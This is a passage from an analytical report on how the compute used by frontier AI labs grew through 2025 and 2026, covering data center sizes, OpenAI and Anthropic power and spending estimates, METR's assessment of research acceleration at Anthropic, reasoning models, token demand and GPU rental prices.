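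Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that operators can also divide a facility among users or run many workloads in parallel. Some chips may be answering customers' requests while others run experiments. Even if a network connects every server, the operator may never use them all as one training cluster.

The largest known training run in early 2025 took place at the largest known site, Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 3, as Pilz and colleagues recorded. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with about 250,000 H100e in Abilene, which was not the largest site at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had that capacity from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026, and twice as much by late May. OpenAI may therefore have used the whole site for a time. Between December and March, however, the largest site at any given time had 470,000 to 690,000 H100e,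 so the run needed only a third to a half of its capacity.

If all of Colossus 2's chips were used for a single 100-day training run, at 40% utilization and 16-bit speeds, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than five times the central estimate for Astra. No developer is known to have done such a run.

Training runs can also exceed the capacity of any single site. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several AI supercomputers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. This requires moving large amounts of data between sites fast enough to keep the chips busy. In June 2026, Epoch AI still considered clusters connecting several campuses uncommon and said developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. That is hard to reconcile with the reports about Gemini, whose largest version set the record for training compute in 2023.

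Splitting training runs across sites may become more attractive as individual sites get harder to power. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading system would need 9 GW by 2030 if earlier trends continued, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected developers to spread training over several locations instead. Training compute could then keep growing even if the largest site stopped getting bigger.

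Some labs already have access to many large sites. Epoch AI's June 2026 data listed Anthropic as a user of six, including New Carlisle and both Colossus sites.

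## The labs' own power, spending and research records

The size of one site is a poor guide to a lab's total computing capacity. OpenAI has disclosed its total as electric power, and outsiders can estimate Anthropic's from its spending and a rival's figures. These totals are more closely tied to decisions about training runs than world chip sales are, but they go back only to 2023.

### OpenAI's disclosed power

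OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to H100-equivalents.

The researchers first estimate a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power rather than the power of whole facilities. If it meant whole facilities, its computing capacity at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million H100e, which they consider surprisingly low.

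Next, they work out which chips used the power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so they assume that the mix of chips it adds each year matches the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of OpenAI's new power would go to the first.

Finally, they divide the power by what each chip needs. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's mix of old and new chips at the end of 2025 averaged about 890 H100e per megawatt. After small corrections, the model estimates 1,950 MW of IT power, which at that average gives 1.74 million H100e.

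| End of year | Power | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 | 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 400,000 | 670 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million | 890 |

Power grew 3x in 2024 and 3.2x in 2025. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, computing capacity grew about 4x each year. That matches the old trend in training compute and shows no sign of a speedup between the two years.

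Rounding alone would hide a modest speed-up, though. The 0.2 GW figure could be 0.15 to 0.25 GW before rounding, and the 0.6 GW figure could be 0.55 to 0.65 GW. Power may therefore have grown as little as 2.2x or as much as 4.3x in 2024, and a single year with that much uncertainty is a poor baseline.

Epoch AI checked its power-based result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The two methods give similar estimates of capacity at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. Capacity therefore grew 4.5x in 2025 by the power method and 3.2x by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power directly and the spending method needs more assumptions.

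Forecasts for 2026 continue the same trend. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5–6 GW by the end of the year, about three times as much power as a year earlier and roughly four times the computing capacity. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, power would grow 2.5x a year from 2025 to 2027, which would be a slowdown.

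### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million a year later, according to Epoch AI. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.7x |
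| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 3.8x |

Anthropic's growth rate is less certain than it looks, because the 2024 estimate is based on spending and the 2025 estimate on power. By December 2024, Anthropic was paying for compute at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year, enough to rent 209,000 H100e around the clock at $1.95 per H100e-hour. For 2025, Epoch AI took the figure of about 1.4 GW that OpenAI gave for Anthropic in a memo to its investors and multiplied it by 865 H100e per megawatt. This ratio is lower than OpenAI's because about half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt.

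Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If it also had 42% of the capacity that the spending method gives for OpenAI, it would have ended the year with about 690,000 H100e, and growth would have been 3.3x instead of 5.7x. That estimate is probably too low, because two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, likely gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e by themselves, and it also rented many Nvidia and Google chips. Much of the capacity probably arrived late in the year, so it had little effect on the annual bill.

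DeepMind's figures depend on a guess about how Google divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that 69% of them were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those. Epoch AI had even less evidence for 2024 and allowed DeepMind's share to be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, so the 3.8x growth rate is unreliable. Meta's AI lab had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had 600,000 to 700,000.

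Anthropic was also catching up, from about half of OpenAI's capacity at the start of 2025 to about two thirds at the end. Its 5.7x growth is therefore weaker evidence about the frontier than OpenAI's 4x to 4.5x.

### Spending through the third quarter of 2026

Spending figures are more recent. In November 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year.

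The next table compares Anthropic's spending with a steady 4x line from 2023. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports and may not cover exactly the same costs.

| Period | Spending, annual rate | 4x line from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $40 billion | $33 billion |

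Spending grew 5.8x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025, and has since grown at about 4.8x a year. The latest quarter is only about 20% above the trend line for the whole period, though a series starting in 2025 would show a clear acceleration.

Spending rose very steeply within 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter, so its spending more than tripled in six months. It can't keep that up for long, since that pace is equivalent to 11x a year.

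OpenAI's spending may also be growing faster than before. It rose 2.4x in 2025, and it would rise another 3.1x in 2026 if the company spends the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says it has committed.

Growth in spending usually understates growth in compute, because chips get cheaper for the work they do:

growth in compute = growth in spending ÷ growth in price per unit of compute

Computing per dollar usually improves by about 30% a year, so compute grows 3.9x a year if spending grows 3x, and 5.2x if spending grows 4x.

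By May 2026, however, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. If a lab paid 30% more for all its compute, tripling its spending would buy only 2.3 times as much. The real effect is smaller because the labs rent most of their chips on long contracts, and the higher prices apply only to new contracts.

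Anthropic may be paying well above its earlier prices for compute. Its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $15 billion a year, covers all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. If the contract covered only Colossus 1, the price would be up to $5.70 per H100e-hour. Including the Colossus 2 capacity lowers that price by an unknown amount.

How much compute the $40 billion buys therefore depends on the price. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was paying about $12 billion a year for roughly 1.19 million H100e, or $1.15 per H100e-hour. At that price, $40 billion would rent 4 million H100e, more than three times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. At $2 per H100e-hour, it would rent 2.3 million, slightly less than twice that capacity. So Anthropic's spending grew faster in 2026, but its compute may not have.

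Anthropic has committed to much larger sums. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 securities filing, the company expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. If its spending grew 4x a year from $40 billion a year, Anthropic would use up the $448 billion in about two years. To stay on its old trend until 2030, it would have to sign far more contracts than it has.

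Lenders have let Anthropic add capacity well ahead of its income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building plan that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, which both profit from TPU sales, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to limit the labs' compute in the near term.

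### A growing share of the world's chips

The Colossus deal is an example of a lab growing faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic gained capacity equal to about a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025, and the deal required no new chips. SpaceXAI gave up the same amount of capacity, so the two companies' total didn't change.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the world's operating capacity if chips take one quarter to install. A year earlier, they had about 0.6 million, or 12% of a world total of roughly 5 million. Their combined compute grew 4.9x in 2025, while the world's grew 3.2x.

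This can't continue indefinitely. If the labs start with a share s and grow by a factor of a each year while the world's capacity grows by a factor of b, their share after t years is

s × (a / b)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's illustration, the labs start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. At those rates, their share would rise by a third each year, to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and then 84% after five years. It would reach 100% seven months later.

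The result is sensitive to both growth rates. The world's installed capacity grew only 2.6x in the year to November 2026, while the two labs grew more than 4x in 2025. The next table starts from the same 20%.

| Growth of the two labs and of the world | Share doubles after | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x and 3x | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 4x and 2.6x | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
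| 5x and 2.6x | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |

The limit would start to matter well before 100%, because other companies need chips too. The five largest labs together already used 38% of operating capacity at the end of 2025, or about half if installation takes two quarters. OpenAI and Anthropic would increasingly have to take capacity from direct competitors.

The industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep the labs' compute growing 4x a year once the existing room for growth runs out. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

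In 2025 and 2026 the labs were still far from this limit.

### Final runs and research compute

The measures of OpenAI's growth in 2025 differ so much that the choice between them decides the answer.

| Measure for OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity at year-end | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5x |
| Power at year-end | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2x |
| Spending on all compute | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4x |
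| Spending on R&D compute | about $5 billion | about $8 billion | 1.6x |
| Final training of the main model | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5, with a smaller run | below 1x |

Timing explains part of the gap. The first two rows compare year-end figures, while the spending rows cover whole years and so miss most of the effect of chips that arrived in the autumn.

The rest reflects how OpenAI used its compute. OpenAI put almost three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, as more went to serving customers. If the same shares applied at year-end, R&D capacity grew 3.2x, from about 280,000 to 900,000 H100e.

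Even OpenAI's largest training run needed only a small part of its R&D compute. The GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 28% of OpenAI's R&D capacity at the end of 2025, so a 100-day run on them would use about 8% of what that capacity could do in a year.

OpenAI could therefore have trained a model with three times as much compute on the chips it already had, if it could connect them and was willing to stop its experiments for three months. The size of the largest run depends at least as much on whether a lab will pause its experiments as on how many chips it has, so total capacity is weak evidence of whether training runs departed from their trend.

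### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see how a lab divides its compute, but in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, saw this at Anthropic while studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment from Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's statement that they also had internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the training compute in each domain and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

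Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

The main finding is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is an index that combines benchmark results into one score. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

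It is also unclear whether this was a change in pace or a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI doing part of the research, and thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025.

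That conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Training compute can fail to explain a doubling and still have grown faster than before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. On a logarithmic scale the two add up, so the pace of progress is

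ln(annual growth in training compute) + ln(annual growth in efficiency)

With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, the combined pace of progress is 1.61 + 1.10, or 2.71, in natural log units. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, training compute would have to grow about 75x a year to double that pace, and nobody has suggested anything close to that. If compute growth had risen from 5x to 7x a year, a clear break from the trend, progress would have been only 12% faster.

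METR's finding therefore rules out an enormous acceleration in Anthropic's training compute, but not the smaller one that the chip and data center figures might allow. Anthropic's internal data on training compute would probably show whether growth sped up there, but they are not public.

### The case for R&D compute

Three weeks after METR published, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if AI lets them produce more ideas and write the code faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments.

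Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)⁰·⁵⁵ × (R&D compute)⁰·⁴⁵

If AI makes labor K times as productive and Anthropic raises R&D compute by the same factor, progress becomes K times as fast. Labor accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Of the 80% that METR credits to AI, 44 percentage points would still be due to AI and 36 would be due to R&D compute.

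If R&D compute had stayed on its old path, AI would have to make labor 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of software progress. With compute rising in step, AI only has to make labor twice as productive.

Tadepalli infers the rise in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the split depends on the size of that rise. If Anthropic raised R&D compute only by the square root of K, AI would still account for about 57 of the 80 points. There are reasons to expect less than a full adjustment: chips were scarce in 2026, rental prices rose, and serving the customers behind Anthropic's fast-growing revenue required the same hardware.

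The spending figures are still consistent with a large rise in R&D compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so R&D made up 60% of the total. Even if that share had fallen to 30% by the third quarter of 2026, R&D spending would have been running at about $12 billion a year, nearly three times the 2025 R&D figure. But R&D compute was already growing before October 2025. Only growth beyond that earlier rate could explain an acceleration, and there is no public figure for the earlier rate.

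If Anthropic added compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the extra progress is an indirect effect of AI, and METR could reasonably include it in the 80%. Tadepalli separates the effect of added compute from the effect of AI because a rule that limited R&D compute would then slow the acceleration. The two are hard to separate in practice, since AI assistants also use compute. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

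METR's and Tadepalli's claims about compute are compatible, because METR's covers the compute used to train models, while Tadepalli's covers all the compute Anthropic uses for research, most of which may never go into a finished model. Anthropic could have tripled its experiments while its largest training run stayed on the old trend or fell below it, much as OpenAI's did in 2025. If Tadepalli is right, part of the labs' recent growth in compute went into faster research, which a count of FLOP in final training runs would not include.

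Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that labs regularly publish how they allocate their compute. If several labs did so for a few years, outsiders could directly compare the growth in compute for final training runs and for research.

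## Evidence on reasoning models as a cause

Reasoning models could have either raised or lowered the compute used in the largest training runs. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. To make a reasoning model, developers have a pretrained model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters so that successful attempts become more likely.

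At first, extra compute improved models more when used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, which favored smaller final training runs. But reasoning models write much longer answers and can work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps. Both take more chips to serve, and customers' payments fund more chips, some of which the labs can use for training. So reasoning models could have slowed the growth of training compute for a while and sped it up later.

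### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a smaller run. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

Until 2024, most large language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. With a split of 100 to 1, tripling post-training compute raises the total by about 2%, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples it.

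Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these techniques could cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and a reasoning model matches its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, since the same article suggests that GPT-4.5 cost almost as much as Grok 4, or close to $500 million.

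The saving doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which should have given an even better result. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning at a larger scale needs many new practice problems and a lot of testing, and each test costs more with a larger model because the model has to generate its own attempts. Anthropic's models were also ahead at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a small one.

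OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, because developing the new methods took many experiments. The 2024 figure of about $5 billion depends on an assumption about how quickly OpenAI wrote off its research computing. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training and wrote off another $1 billion of research computing, which Epoch AI treated as one year's share of $2 billion in purchases written off over two years. Assuming four years instead would raise the 2024 total to $7 billion, still less than the $8–9 billion estimated for 2025.

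A rival explanation is that OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Using around half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", in You's words, when it also needed them for customers and experiments.

A chip shortage can explain why GPT-5 wasn't a 10²⁷ FLOP model, but not why it was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained earlier with fewer chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, and OpenAI had more than ten times that number. The returns to reinforcement learning better explain the drop. Disappointment with GPT-4.5 also supports this explanation, as You believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

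GPT-5 was an extreme case of a slowdown in compute growth among the best-performing models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of these models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 4–5x a year would have multiplied it by 32 to 56. The models trained with the most compute, such as Grok 4, were not clearly the best, so the largest runs stayed on trend for a time while the leading models fell below it. Defining the frontier by compute therefore misses part of the slowdown that reasoning models caused.

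### When the catch-up ends

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, because reinforcement learning can improve a model with little extra compute only while it is a small part of total training compute. It cited an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. The table applies that rate to a lab that keeps pretraining fixed at 100 units and starts with 1 unit of reinforcement learning.

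| Months | Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Total compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 1x |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 1.1x |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 2x |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 11x |

For the first four months, the growth in reinforcement learning compute hardly affects the total. After eight months, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold increase would make the run 11 times its original size. No lab could keep that up, since even OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown only about 4x a year.

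A lab that started on this path in September 2024 would have reached the eight-month row by May 2025. Yet in September 2025 Epoch AI still thought the pace might last about another year. Reinforcement learning compute must therefore have started well below 1% of pretraining compute, or grown more slowly than the estimate. There seems to be no public figure for its growth since then, so it is unclear whether the catch-up ended in 2026 as expected.

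A temporary surge in reinforcement learning compute would cause a one-time jump in total training compute without permanently changing its growth rate. If pretraining stays on its old trend and reinforcement learning goes from almost nothing to an equal share, total training compute ends up twice as high as the trend predicted, which equals about five months of growth at 5x a year. After that, the total can grow only as fast as the compute a lab is willing to commit to training. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately, so the jump might not appear in its trend at all.

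The forecast for GPT-6 seems to have been right. The central estimate for GPT-6 Astra is higher than both the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 and the upper limit implied by OpenAI's spending. But this recovery is easy to mistake for an acceleration. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 used less, the training compute of OpenAI's flagship models grew by more than 11x a year from GPT-5 to Astra, even though Astra is probably still below the long-run trend of 4x a year.

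Epoch AI also said the recovery might not come, mainly if there was too little good pretraining data or too few practice problems for reinforcement learning. It noted that "training compute" was getting harder to define. For example, if a lab uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is debatable whether the compute used to train the large model belongs in the small model's total.

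### Revenue from agents

The first argument for an upward push is revenue growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so that customers moving from one to the other don't count as growth. It uses the run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The combined figure tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, a pace of about 6.5x a year.

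Most of the 2026 increase came from Anthropic, whose run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion in August, about triple the figure a year earlier.

You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for wide use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Coding agents depend on the training methods behind reasoning models, so this links the revenue surge to those methods fairly directly. However, revenue also grows as more people start using existing products, and the totals don't separate that growth from growth due to better models. The surge could also be brief. ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought OpenAI more than tenfold revenue growth by 2023, but growth fell to 3x in 2024.

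Revenue takes time to affect a training run. A lab has to sign a contract for chips, and installing them takes up to two quarters after the sale. The lab then needs about 100 days for pretraining, followed by post-training. Revenue from spring 2026 could therefore hardly have influenced a model released by September. If the surge raises training compute, most of the effect should appear in models from 2027 onwards.

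Investors can shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, as Anthropic's lenders did. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing capacity grew 4.9x in 2025, at least as fast as their revenue seems to have grown, so the buildup didn't simply follow sales. But if investors can fund chips based on expected revenue, the date of the revenue surge is weaker evidence about the cause, because the buildup could have begun any time after investors started to believe in reasoning models.

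### Demand for tokens and the capacity to serve it

Revenue depends on prices as well as use, so the number of tokens that models process is a more direct measure of demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had been growing around 10x a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x a year.

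To estimate capacity, the researchers calculated how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, and adjusted the results to match 111 real tests of the model's predecessor. They assumed that the world's roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips ran only this model.

| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
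| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| Long agent session | 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

By one calculation, the same chips produce one-fortieth as many output tokens in long agent sessions as in general use. Each new token takes more work because the agent has to take account of everything it has read and done so far. The calculation probably exaggerates the gap because it treats each request as a fresh start. Most of an agent's input repeats earlier steps, as SemiAnalysis explains, and the operator can store and reuse the results of processing it.

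The gap between 10x and 3.4x is uncertain, partly because the token counts include both small and large models, and small models need far less computing per token. Companies have also cut prices and made their models more efficient, which increases the number of tokens without a matching increase in chips. Still, Epoch AI pointed out that Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours, which a company with spare chips would have little reason to do.

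Later in 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that inference capacity for agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6x. The figures differ because the capacity measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, a change Li (2026) made in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

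Those matter because running a model has two stages. The chips first process all the input tokens in parallel, which mainly requires fast arithmetic. They then produce the output one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory. The arithmetic units are often idle until this data arrives, so a chip with faster memory can serve more agents even if its rated FLOP/s stays the same.

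The 4.6x figure shows that the industry became much better at serving agents, but not that it built computing power faster. It combines 2.6x growth in raw compute, which is close to the rate of the previous two years, with a 1.8x improvement in performance per unit of raw compute. That improvement doesn't show that chipmakers were responding to reasoning models. Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips in large numbers by early 2025, only months after o1, so it must have designed them before o1's release.

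Better inference chips may still improve training without raising the measured FLOP count. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering a customer's query. With these chips, a lab could generate more attempts from the same number of rated operations.

### Rental prices in 2026

Chip rental prices help distinguish rising demand from rising supply. If the industry had simply started building faster, chips would have become easier to get and rents should have fallen. If buyers wanted more than the industry could build, rents should have risen.

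H100 rental prices rose for most of 2026. They went up by about 30% up to May, according to Epoch AI, and rose again in late summer. In early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 a month before, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A four-year-old chip would normally get cheaper, but companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips were apparently renting old ones instead.

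These prices depend on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, based on only 36 listings. Comparing a price from one measure with a later price from the other could therefore show a rise of 29% or a fall of 22% even if prices had not changed.

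Rental prices then fell. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia hardware. According to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary of that report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Parekh's *AI* (2026) adds that Ornn's price for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, had dropped 24% since mid-October, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s.

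This may have had causes other than a fall in demand for AI. 财联社 lists new US export controls, which left more chips on the American market, higher financing costs, and delays in building data centers. A lab can't use more chips until it has a finished data center to put them in, however many customers it has. Anthropic's 50,000 H200s have about the same rated speed as 50,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the capacity it had at the end of 2025. By Parekh's figures, the rent for a B200 was still 48% higher than in late August.

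Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's cut but said that prices for large clusters, which are used to train big models, were still rising. If he is right, demand for training was holding up better than demand for small rentals. But Musk's company rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying their prices are rising.

Until the autumn, then, demand grew faster than supply. This fits the idea that agents drove the market, but the same chips are used for training, agents and everything else, and rental prices don't indicate how the chips are used or whether construction sped up. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, with no sign of faster growth in 2026. The extra demand seems to have raised the price of chips more than their number.

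High GPU rental prices could even have held training runs back. Renting 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for 100 days, or 240 million GPU-hours, would have cost $1.6 billion at the September price of $6.75 an hour for a B200. Labs pay less under long contracts, but when they use those chips for training, they give up the revenue the chips could have earned from customers. That lost revenue grows as customers become willing to pay more for agents.

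### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

AI models began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: a general index of benchmark scores, an index of mathematics tests, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the results up to a cutoff date and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. They repeated the test with later cutoffs.

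On all measures except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The speedup may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that show it consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. On WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the results best. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change.

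The date is also less clear than the two lines make it look. Tech Jack Solutions reported that another Epoch AI analysis found the general index rising 8.2 points a year before a break in early 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. That break came months before o1. Either the fitted date is slightly off, which is common with so few models, or something else was already speeding up progress.

Reasoning training improved performance by using compute more efficiently, so none of this is evidence that training compute grew faster. If the new techniques matched the effect of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, they would have raised scores as much as about 17 months of compute growth at 5x a year (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years), even if training compute had stayed the same.

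Reasoning models also use more compute while answering, which raises their scores but isn't part of training. Epoch AI notes that longer answers, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so its data can't separate their effects. Higher capability also doesn't necessarily mean more training compute. GPT-5 is the clearest example, since it set new records with a smaller training run than its predecessor. The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the general index in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

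### What timing can establish

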